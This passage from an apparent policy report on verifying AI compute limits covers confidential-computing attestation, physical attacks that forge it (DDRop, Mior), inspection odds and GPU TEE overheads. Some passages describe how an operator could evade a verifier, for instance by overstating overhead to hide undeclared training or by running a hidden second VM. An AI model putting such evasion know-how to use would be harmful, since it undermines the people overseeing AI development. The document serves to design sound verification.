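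Patching Fabricked didn't end attacks of this kind. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported in November that another attack, Mior, also allows forged reports on SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), and an operator controls both.

The DDRop attack lets someone with control of a server's software and brief physical access forge attestation on Intel TDX, using equipment that costs less than $200. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the researchers came from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. The attack also affects Intel SGX on large servers and, to a lesser extent, AMD SEV-SNP. All three lack a guarantee of memory freshness, and the researchers say a simple software patch can't supply one.

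Both manufacturers accepted the findings and replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. They had taken the same position in 2025, when other researchers read encrypted data from current server memory. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), kept the attack out of scope for its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and for Xeon 6. In a separate statement on earlier physical attacks, Intel acknowledged that those attacks could expose SGX attestation keys. TDX depends on SGX to sign its quotes, so those keys matter to a verifier even if the operator runs no SGX programs.

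The manufacturers' answer, that physical attacks are out of scope, is fair to a cloud customer, whose provider has a reputation to protect and would have to hide an attack from many employees. In governance, it excludes attacks by the main suspect, the operator under inspection, who always has physical access. No contract with the verifier obliges Intel or AMD to treat vulnerability to such attacks as a defect.

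Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws even when they consider the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor, which signs SEV-SNP reports. AMD called the attack out of scope but fixed the flaw as an extra layer of defense. A treaty body that bought or licensed enough hardware might persuade manufacturers to do this more often. Firmware can't repair every physical weakness, though. Missing freshness, for example, is a property of the memory system.

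### What the remedies would cover

The most direct remedy is to control physical access to the servers. DDRop requires somebody to install equipment, so guards, cameras and locked racks would help if the verifier controlled them. Random inspections are cheaper than a permanent presence, but the operator could remove its equipment before the inspector arrived and keep whatever it had learned. An inspector would therefore have to look for signs that somebody had opened the server.

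Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves signs. The simplest form is a numbered seal on the case. Petrie and Aarne's proposed enclosure erases its secrets when it detects an intrusion, and could blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Neither is practical for an ordinary server without new maintenance rules, because technicians routinely replace failed memory modules and GPUs, and each repair would break a seal. The verifier would have to attend repairs or let the operator swap only whole sealed servers.

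Stronger memory protection would make the attacks harder. TDX has a cryptographic integrity mode and a weaker logical mode (Intel, 2026), and Intel recommends the cryptographic mode as additional protection in its statement on physical attacks. A verifier should require the cryptographic mode where the processor supports it. But this mode doesn't guarantee freshness, so it can't fully prevent an attack that exploits stale data.

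Protecting all the memory of a 2 TB server against replay would take 256 GB of version numbers like those in early SGX. A chipmaker could reduce this by protecting only the memory that holds signing keys and counters, where 1 GB would need 128 MB of version numbers. Doing so would make keys harder to steal, but an operator could still tamper with the rest of the guest after it had attested.

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several keys held by different parties. Suppose a verifier puts the chance that a given manufacturer would help an operator cheat at 5%. If two manufacturers had to sign the same statement and would decide independently, the chance that both would help is

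0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If one government can order both signers to cooperate, the chance remains about 5%. The second signer should therefore come from a state with opposing interests. Requiring every signature also lets any one signer block the evidence, so the parties might prefer to require two out of three.

Finding a second chip that can observe the same facts is harder. A security chip from another manufacturer could measure the host's firmware at startup. But it couldn't inspect the CPU's internals to confirm that the hardware was isolating a guest, and if it signed only what the CPU reported, its signature would add no evidence. Independent evidence about the CPU's work has to come from outside the CPU, for example by repeating a sample of the work on another company's processors.

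Open-source designs exist for the root of trust, the small component that holds a machine's keys and starts the chain of measurements. OpenTitan is one, and Caliptra is a similar design for use inside larger chips. Anyone can read them, and rival states could review the same files. Ansari notes that Petrie's FlexHEG work recommends either one for the guarantee processor. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, and expects more to follow, as happened with the encryption standards and operating-system kernels that mutually suspicious parties share.

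Gloria Z concedes that fabrication remains opaque even for open designs, so a reviewer of the design still doesn't know what the factory made. An open root of trust would also be a small part of a CPU whose cores, memory controller and isolation hardware stay secret. It wouldn't by itself fix the flaws described above, which affected how SEV-SNP and TDX protect memory. The manufacturer would still certify the keys unless the parties set up their own certificate authority. Open designs could eventually lead to hardware that a rival state can inspect, but they don't help with servers already in use.

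### Tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof

No remedy can fully protect a chip from an owner with enough time and money. Ansari argues that governance doesn't require full protection, and he sets a different standard for each of three groups of attackers.

Commercial companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly attack software, for example by modifying badly protected firmware or disguising their workloads. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips with tools sold on the open market. For both, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits. Ansari maintains that even a state couldn't afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, so for states the standard is that an attack leaves evidence somebody can later find through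 inspections, laboratory examination of chips or discrepancies in a registry.

His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations about nuclear material against what inspectors find. The agency can't prevent a state from diverting material, but it tries to make detection likely. This is a sensible standard for a treaty, since a state that expects to be caught may decide that cheating isn't worth it, and waiting for perfect hardware would mean having no treaty.

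The argument that attacks don't scale depends on how many machines an operator needs. In the 10,000-GPU cluster used earlier to estimate hidden computation, each of the 1,250 servers has eight GPUs that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In a year one server can do

8 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Four servers with forged evidence could therefore reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. If inspectors opened 125 servers at random, a tenth of the total, their chance of picking at least one of the four would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

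| Training limit (FLOP) | Servers needed for one year | Chance that 125 inspections include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 | 34% |
| 10²⁵ | 40 | 99% |
| 10²⁶ | 400 | More than 99.9% |

At 40% of full speed, the operator would need ten servers for the strictest limit, and the chance would rise to 65%. These figures also assume that an inspector who opens the right server recognizes what happened to it. Ansari's case is strong for limits of 10²⁵ FLOP and above. For a limit of 10²⁴, a state could afford to attack every chip it needed, and inspectors would have to open about 660 servers for a 95% chance of picking one of the four.

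DDRop also casts doubt on Ansari's division of attackers, which assigns physical attacks to well-funded groups and states. The DDRop equipment costs under $200, which any company that runs a data center can afford. Fewer companies have the skill to use it, but the researchers have released their design and code, so a verifier should expect commercial operators to be capable of physical attacks too.

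Some attacks leave nothing for an inspector to find. A forgery done in software doesn't break any seals, and the operator controls the logs on its own host that might contain evidence of it. If a manufacturer gives the operator copies of the chips' keys, this leaves no trace at the data center or on the chips.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because one hidden change can spread across a whole production run. But if every chip in a run has the same alteration, a laboratory could find it by taking apart a few chips picked at random, provided the examiners know what the correct design looks like. Open designs would help with that comparison. A change confined to a small batch for one operator would be much harder to catch, so the verifier should pick the samples itself from the chips that the operator is about to install.

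Ansari lists several further limits to the comparison with nuclear inspections. Nuclear material is radioactive, which makes it easier to detect at a border than a chip. The IAEA took decades to build and depends on the consent of its members. Model weights are digital, so people can copy them without anything going missing from an inventory. Because copying is possible, the timing of inspections matters. If a hidden run takes 116 days and inspectors come once a year, they may find a broken seal after the operator has copied the finished model elsewhere, and confiscating the server then wouldn't undo the training.

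Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for a company. It is also reasonable for a state when the limit is high, inspections are frequent and the verifier trusts the chipmaker. When the state under inspection has authority over the chipmaker, the verifier should give a valid attestation little more weight than the operator's own declaration. The verifier would have to test that declaration by recording network traffic with equipment the state doesn't control and rerunning samples of the work on its own machines.

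## What confidential computing costs in speed

A verifier can get evidence from a confidential virtual machine (CVM) only if the operator trains inside one, and an operator will resist an agreement that makes its cluster much slower. In 2026 tests, confidential mode barely slowed arithmetic on the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips. Optimizer offloading is therefore a hard case, because it moves gradients and weights between the CPU and GPU at every training step.

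### Paired tests on eight B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one server with two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files. For the confidential run, they changed only two things: they put the GPUs in confidential mode and ran the guest as a TDX trust domain. The results therefore combine the slowdown from protecting the CPU and the GPU. They rebooted the server between runs because leftovers from earlier programs had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

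| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% less throughput |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% less throughput |
| Serving a small model on one GPU with unpatched software | 34% to 39% less throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13% more time per step |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% more time per step |
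| Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The small slowdowns in serving depend on the workload as well as the software. The 3% loss applies to answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss was about 14%, because the GPUs spent more of their time processing prompts, which requires heavy traffic between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the overhead looks small. NVIDIA also benefits. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports NVIDIA's own tests on B300 GPUs, which found throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for serving a larger model. Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another confidential-computing company, measured losses of 13% to 28% on a B300 generating text at full load with the default settings of vLLM, a popular serving program.

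### Why the losses vary so much

Each small program that the CPU launches on a GPU is a kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). On a single B200, launching one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid use the difference, about 12 microseconds, to predict how much longer a step of text generation will take:

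added time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

In one vLLM test, each step needed about 185 kernel launches, which should add 2.2 milliseconds in confidential mode. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made the step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Each launch took longer in an eight-GPU guest, at about 31 microseconds.

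Copies cause another delay. A serving program normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program must wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This wait caused most of the 34% to 39% loss in the table. Moving the copy to a separate CPU thread and using full CUDA graphs reduced the loss on one GPU to less than 1%.

Yin and Wang disagree that launches explain vLLM's slowdown. They traced almost all of a 26% loss to 1,138 small copies, which averaged 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. The two teams tested different models and GPUs, so both explanations may be right. Either way, software loses little speed if it crosses the link between CPU and GPU rarely and in large blocks.

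Results on the older Hopper GPUs varied just as widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on an H100. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 63% on an H200 with one request at a time and 35% with 64 at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) concludes that operators should measure each model instead of assuming a fixed overhead.

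Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their speed, because they finish the arithmetic sooner while the encrypted link stays about as slow. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same serving software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

### Training on one server

For the 41-billion-parameter model, a training step took 13.95 seconds normally and 15.8 seconds in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid summarize the training slowdown as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 24% they measured with 8-bit numbers. Training should be faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but their 8-bit run was slower even without confidential mode, so poor tuning may account for some of the 24%.

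Other tests found larger slowdowns. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight B300s. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 21% when they trained all the parameters and by 30% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They suggest that LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs nearly as much coordination, so fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the total. They ran each test once per mode. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI services, though these results are unfavorable to its product.

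The two teams also explain the slowdown differently. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They measured all-reduce, the operation that adds up results from several GPUs, at 185 GB per second normally and 156 in confidential mode. (They report this as a 10% loss, but the figures work out to 16%.) At the lower speed, each exchange takes 19% longer. For that to make the whole step 13% longer, exchanges would have had to take up about 70% of the normal step, which seems too high for a well-tuned run.

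Verma and Drean found that confidential mode adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs and 9 to 13 between Hopper GPUs. Encryption can't explain the delay on Hopper, because its confidential mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Even so, full fine-tuning of another model on eight H200s, which are Hopper GPUs, lost 18% of its speed. In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also lose multicast, which lets the NVLink switches do some of the addition. The training slowdown therefore probably has several causes, including kernel launches and the fixed delay per exchange.

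An operator could exploit this uncertainty to hide work from a verifier that tries to account for all of a cluster's capacity. It could tune its software to lose 12% of throughput, declare a loss of 21%, and use the other 9% for undeclared work between jobs. In the 10,000-GPU cluster considered earlier, that would be enough for 10²⁴ operations in about 13 days at full speed. Confidential mode disables the profiling tools that could reveal the difference, so the verifier should itself time the approved training software on the same type of server.

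### How fast data reaches the GPU

Offloading depends on the speed of copies between host memory and the GPU. Without trusted I/O, the CPU has to encrypt this data in software and pass it through a staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid give host-to-GPU copy speeds of about 10 GB per second and 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode.

The 10 GB figure comes from a test of different transfer sizes on a single B200. Blocks of 4 KB moved at only 0.13 GB per second because each transfer has a fixed setup time, while blocks of 64 MB reached 9.64 GB per second. One and four CPU threads both reached 10.2 GB per second, but 16 threads reached only 5.4. Asad and Grunseid base their limit of one CPU core per GPU on this test.

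Asad and Grunseid compare the 3.5 GB per second figure with 51.6 GB per second when confidential mode is off. They don't state the transfer size, the number of threads or the type of memory, so nobody can tell exactly why the figure is lower. The type of memory may be one reason. Programs normally speed up copies with pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly, but Verma and Drean found that pinned memory was slower than ordinary memory in confidential mode.

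| Test of copies to the GPU | Normal speed (GB/s) | Confidential speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, 64 MB blocks | Not given | 9.6 |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, conditions not stated | 51.6 | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean, B300, pinned memory | 55.7 | 4 to 11 |
| Verma and Drean, B300, ordinary memory | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Yin and Wang, B300, one CUDA context | 55.5 | 11.3 |
| Yin and Wang, B300, several processes | 55.6 | 34.2 |

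The limit of one core per GPU seems to apply to each CUDA context, not to the GPU as a whole. A context is a program's session with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid added threads within a single context, but when Yin and Wang used several processes, each with its own context, the total speed tripled.

Contexts are slow to create (eight took 5.2 seconds), but a program can keep them open and reuse them. Yin and Wang reused contexts and made other improvements, which together cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. A training program could likewise create its contexts once, at the start of a run that lasts for days.

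### An offloaded training step

Suppose an operator trains an 80-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with the optimizer on the host. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 160 GB, so each GPU needs 20 GB of new weights after every update. Sending them to one GPU takes:

- 20 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 0.4 seconds at the normal speed
- 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds at the speed of the single-GPU test
- 20 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 5.7 seconds at the lower confidential speed

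Each GPU also has to return 20 GB of gradients, which roughly doubles these times. How much this slows training depends on how long the GPUs compute between transfers. In Asad and Grunseid's normal 16-bit run, each GPU performed 6.27 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At six operations per parameter and token, a batch of 100,000 tokens would take eight such GPUs

(6 × 8 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵) ÷ (8 × 6.27 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.6 seconds

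A batch of one million tokens would take 96 seconds. The table compares the extra transfer time with these two GPU times, assuming that transfers and computation don't overlap.

| Copy speed (GB/s) | Weights and gradients | Extra time compared with normal | Added to a 9.6-second step | Added to a 96-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6 (normal) | 0.8 s | None | None | None |
| 34.2 (several processes) | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 4% | 0.4% |
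| 10 | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | 34% | 3.4% |
| 3.5 | 11.4 s | 10.7 s | 111% | 11% |

The slower link might hardly affect training with very large batches, but fine-tuning steps with small batches could take a third longer or even twice as long. This is in addition to the 11% to 21% slowdown that confidential mode causes without offloading.

The comparison also somewhat favors confidential mode. Offloading software normally hides much of the transfer time by sending gradients while the GPU is still computing others, but Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, a copy meant to run in the background blocks the CPU thread that requested it. Developers could move these copies to separate threads, as they did for serving, but none of these tests did this with an offloaded optimizer. Asad and Grunseid expect encryption to scale with the number of GPUs but give no figure for eight GPUs copying data from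 the host at once.

Systems that keep the weights in host memory would slow down more. In the offloading work described earlier, Yuan and colleagues stream a 120-billion-parameter model through one GPU. Streaming its 240 GB of weights once would take at least 4.3 seconds at the B300's normal transfer speed and 21 seconds at the confidential speed for one context.

Asad and Grunseid advise against offloading or streaming weights during confidential inference, and the same reasoning applies to training. Many operators could follow this advice. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory, enough at 12 bytes per parameter for a model of about 190 billion parameters, not counting intermediate results. Operators training smaller models could keep the optimizer on the GPUs and avoid most of the traffic between GPUs and host. The slowdown would mainly affect operators with larger models or fewer GPUs. An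 agreement that required attested hosts would give those operators a reason to buy more GPUs or to ask for an exemption for the host.

If trusted I/O restored the normal copy speed, sending 20 GB would take 0.4 seconds instead of 2. Verma and Drean expect trusted I/O to close much of the gap, but Asad and Grunseid note that their system did not yet support it. Nobody has published a measurement for these GPUs. Faster access to host memory would not restore multicast or remove the delays on NVLink.

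### Computation on the host CPU

The optimizer also has to run inside the CVM. The closest measurements come from Chrapek and colleagues, who ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel CPUs using AMX, CPU hardware that speeds up matrix multiplication. On a single CPU, TDX reduced performance by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. Part of that loss comes from virtualization, and compared with an ordinary virtual machine, the loss was 3.0% to 7.0%. Using AMX reduced the relative overhead.

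The loss rose to 12–24% when the program used two CPUs. The processors encrypt data passing between them, and the TDX software of the time could not reliably keep data in the memory attached to the CPU using it. The two-CPU result is more relevant to a verifier that wants one approved guest to occupy a whole server. Running one guest per CPU might reduce the loss, but it would split the GPUs between two guests.

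These tests measured inference, not the Adam update, but generating text on a CPU also requires reading the model's weights repeatedly, so the results are a reasonable guide to work limited by memory speed. If two Intel CPUs could match the Grace CPU's speed in *SuperOffload*, updating 80 billion parameters would take about 3 seconds. Even a 24% loss of speed from protecting the CPU would add less than a second, while transfers over the GPU link at 10 GB per second would add 3.2 seconds.

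Chrapek and colleagues did not test AMD's SEV-SNP. They cite earlier benchmarks in which its overhead was close to TDX's, but those benchmarks don't show how SEV-SNP performs with matrix hardware or an offloaded optimizer.

The low CPU overhead also helps an operator who wants to hide a workload. A second confidential VM on the same host could train an undeclared model at more than three quarters of normal speed, so isolation does little to limit what host CPUs can compute outside the attested guest.

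### Training across many servers

The largest training runs use thousands of servers, but none of these tests covers more than one. Asad and Grunseid did not test transfers between servers, and Yin and Wang left the network for future work. These tests therefore don't measure the speed of one training run spread over many attested servers with encrypted networking.

One reason to expect a large slowdown is that confidential mode stops network cards from exchanging data with GPUs directly, so the traffic has to pass through the staging buffers on both servers. In a common method of adding up gradients across many servers, each GPU sends almost twice the size of its gradients and receives the same amount. For the 80-billion-parameter model, that is up to 40 GB in each direction. An 800-gigabit-per-second network card could send 40 GB in 0.4 seconds, but passing it through a staging buffer at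 10 GB per second would take 4 seconds.

Encrypting the data again for the network should be less of a problem. Asad and Grunseid report a limit of 13.9 GB per second for one CPU core. A server with eight GPUs would have to encrypt 320 GB and decrypt 320 GB at each step, which would take one core about 46 seconds, or 64 cores about 0.7 seconds if the software could divide the work evenly.

Offloading could reduce the overhead of using several servers. It already sends the gradients to the host for the optimizer, so the hosts could add them up and return only the new weights to the GPUs. Each GPU would send 20 GB and receive 20 GB, as on a single server. An operator that had to use attested hosts might therefore find offloading less wasteful in a large cluster than the single-server example suggests. This is only an estimate, and it leaves out delays from coordinating thousands of machines.

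*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average when they had to encrypt the gradients they exchanged. Combining small exchanges into larger ones reduced this to 3.03 times. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic far more efficiently, so these figures don't predict their performance. But combining small exchanges may still help on a network whose traffic has to pass through the CPU.

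Newer products may change the slowdown again. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" for the Rubin generation, but this is a marketing claim, not a benchmark. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which protects models and data on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. The 2026 benchmarks all predate that launch and used virtual machines.

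## Where the technology can be deployed

An operator can attest a host and its GPUs together only if the CPU has a TEE, the GPU has a confidential mode, and the firmware and drivers for both are compatible. Eight-GPU servers with recent Intel or AMD processors meet these conditions. The Blackwell racks that NVIDIA sells for large clusters don't, because their Grace CPUs lack confidential computing.

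### Current platforms

| Platform | TEE on the host CPU | Several GPUs in one guest | Joint attestation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 with an AMD or Intel host | Yes | Eight, with plaintext NVLink | Yes | Shipping |
| B200 with an AMD or Intel host | Yes | Up to eight, with encrypted NVLink | Yes | Shipping |
| B300 with an AMD or Intel host | Yes | Eight in outside tests | Unconfirmed | Shipping, but absent from NVIDIA's released support list |
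| RTX PRO 6000 with an AMD or Intel host | Yes | No | Yes | Shipping |
| Blackwell NVL72 racks with Grace CPUs | No | No | No | Racks shipping, host TEE absent |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Whole rack, according to NVIDIA | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Racks shipping, rack-wide TEE a manufacturer's claim |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | Yes with Vera; depends on the CPU otherwise | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Announced |
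| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the compatibility list for its confidential-container software, covers four generations of host CPU: AMD's Milan and Genoa, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the same four. NVIDIA has validated these combinations, but others can work. CENSUS used H100s with Intel's older Sapphire Rapids CPUs, and the example server in NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* has AMD EPYC 9555 processors, which are newer than Genoa. The released list also omits the B300, but a draft edition of *Supported Platforms* includes it, and two of the speed tests described earlier ran B300s in confidential mode.

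A verifier shouldn't simply adopt NVIDIA's list. Researchers have extracted fused secrets from Milan-generation chips, so an operator with the same skills could forge reports for a Milan host that NVIDIA fully supports.

Intel's composite service expects TDX evidence, so operators with AMD hosts need another way to combine reports. One option is Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs ordinary cloud applications inside CVMs. As NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes it, an attestation service compares the evidence with a policy and can pass the GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking.

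NVIDIA's list requires the operator to put every GPU in the server into confidential mode and assign them all to one guest. A supported server therefore has no GPU left for a second, undeclared guest. But this is only a condition of support, so the verifier should still count the GPUs. The rule also prevents an operator from running one guest per CPU, which might have reduced the overhead on servers with two CPUs.

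For accelerators from other companies, a verifier would have to start with each maker's current documents. This gap matters because Google trains its own models on TPUs. The composite formats covered earlier take evidence from NVIDIA GPUs, so even another company's chip that supports attestation would need its own reference values and probably new checking software.

### Feasibility and the multi-GPU question

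Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring R&D (plausible but without working prototypes) and speculative. He rates attesting AI workloads with TEEs as requiring R&D. The "central limitation", in his view, is that GPU confidential computing doesn't yet support several GPUs.

Ansari made this point in April 2026, citing Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report, but by then it was out of date. Protected PCIe, the mode that gives one guest eight Hopper GPUs, requires driver 570 or later according to NVIDIA's guide, and NVIDIA's *580TRD1 Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list it as supported. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had trained models on eight B200s in a single guest.

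NVIDIA's products may have added to the confusion because they gained the feature at different times. According to NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, the early-access version of its container software worked only on AMD hosts and gave each container one GPU. That version used a 580-series driver, which already supported eight Hopper GPUs in an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

Ansari's broader objection still holds. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and attesting eight-GPU servers individually does not yet attest the whole cluster. The parts of the problem therefore deserve different ratings on his scale. Attesting the software on one Intel or AMD server is currently deployable. Linking many servers into one attested training run is probably near-term, because most of the missing work is engineering. Producing evidence that can't be forged by an operator with physical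 access still requires R&D. Ansari makes a similar distinction for chips that need a signed license to keep running. He calls a version built on existing commercial TEEs near-term but thinks one that can resist a determined adversary requires R&D.

He also considers SEV-SNP less relevant to frontier AI because it mainly attests the CPU. That is a fair reason to rank it below GPU attestation if the accelerator is the only concern, but CPU attestation is why a verifier would use SEV-SNP to extend governance to the host.

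### Grace and Vera Rubin racks

NVIDIA sells the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. It lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Grace's successor, Vera. NVIDIA also says many of today's largest AI deployments run on Blackwell NVL72 racks. Joint attestation of CPUs and GPUs is therefore missing from machines that a verifier would especially want to check.

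Exempting these racks would leave a large gap. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU, the figure used earlier, one rack performs 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and would take

10²⁴ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 161 days

to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁶, an operator would need about 44 racks for a year. An agreement with a high limit could tolerate a few exempt racks, but one with the strictest limit could not tolerate any.

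The replacement, Vera Rubin NVL72, has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA claims the rack forms a single TEE across the CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. The company lists encryption for traffic between CPUs and GPUs, between GPUs, and over PCIe, where the rack uses the TDISP protocol for trusted I/O. Customers can check the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload through NVIDIA's attestation service, or use stored results in a data center with no outside connection.

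The new design also gives operators more reason to use the host. Each Vera CPU can have 1.5 TB of memory, so a rack can have 54 TB, enough for a model of 4.5 trillion parameters at 12 bytes each. The link between CPU and GPU has twice the bandwidth of Grace's.

NVIDIA's description is a manufacturer's claim, and a verifier should ask for independent tests before relying on it. Several questions would need answers:

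- Does one verdict bind all 108 processors, or does the verifier get a separate verdict for each tray?
- Does the encrypted memory detect replay by someone with physical access?
- What happens to the evidence when the rack changes? NVIDIA says staff can swap compute and switch trays while jobs continue and the switches route traffic around the missing part. A verifier would need proof that a new tray had attested before it joined the job.

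NVIDIA also says that it supplies the reference values, including those for the running workload. It could do this for its own software but not for an operator's private training program, so someone else would have to approve that program's hashes. In the June talk mentioned earlier, NVIDIA's engineers still listed securely binding separate components as a problem for the industry to solve.

The racks are becoming common. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced rack-scale confidential computing at the CES trade show, with systems due from partners in the second half of the year. NVIDIA now says the platform is shipping and ramping into full production. In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, an NVIDIA executive says the company makes more than 1,000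 racks a month and that Amazon and Google Cloud use them in production. At that rate, NVIDIA could make the roughly 1,400 racks in a 100,000-GPU cluster in about six weeks. These reports don't show that any customer has turned on the rack-wide TEE.

An operator that prefers separate servers could buy the HGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight Rubin GPUs and either Vera or x86 CPUs (the type Intel and AMD make). The CPU would determine what kind of evidence the verifier gets about the host.

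### The end of SGX

Intel announced in October 2026 that its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last Xeons with SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* explains that Intel will concentrate on TDX because customers prefer to protect whole virtual machines. Intel didn't cite security as a reason. It will continue to support and patch existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

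The retirement of SGX matters to verifiers because TDX currently depends on an SGX enclave to turn the CPU's local report into a signed quote. The first Xeon after Diamond Rapids will therefore need another way to sign quotes. Intel plans "enhanced attestation mechanisms" for TDX but has given no dates, and Tom's Hardware doesn't explain what will replace the quoting enclave. One possible design is to have a dedicated security processor sign the reports, as AMD does.

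Existing servers will keep working as before. For newer ones, verifiers will probably need new certificates, reference values and policy fields. An agreement should therefore state what the evidence has to prove and leave the format to a technical annex that the parties can update.

Replacing the SGX quoting enclave could improve security by removing the SGX keys that researchers have extracted in physical attacks. It could also make the signing code harder to check, because outsiders might not be able to rebuild the new signer from source code the way CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave. TDX would still lack memory freshness.

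The end of support will cause a separate problem for Diamond Rapids servers still running in the 2030s. If researchers find a flaw in the quoting enclave after Intel stops issuing patches, the verifier will have to reject those servers or accept evidence that their operators could forge.

### What an update can fix

Many servers already have the necessary chips but have the features turned off. To turn them on in an AMD server with an H100, according to Nertney's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (2023), an operator had to change several BIOS settings, install version 1.51 or later of AMD's SEV firmware, build a custom Linux kernel with two patches from NVIDIA, and switch the GPU's mode with a privileged command on the host. The firmware update only required copying a file and rebooting.

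The software has since become easier to install. NVIDIA's current list specifies the default kernel of Ubuntu 25.10, a standard Linux release. But the oldest firmware that can start a confidential guest may be unsafe, so a verifier would have to require versions with AMD's fix for Fabricked.

Updating a whole cluster takes care because versions have to match. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU firmware and driver, and warns that one Hopper firmware release could make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus during startup in Protected PCIe mode. Once operators install release 1.8.0 or later, they can't return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This helps the verifier by preventing operators from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, but it also gives operators a reason to test each update before installing it everywhere.

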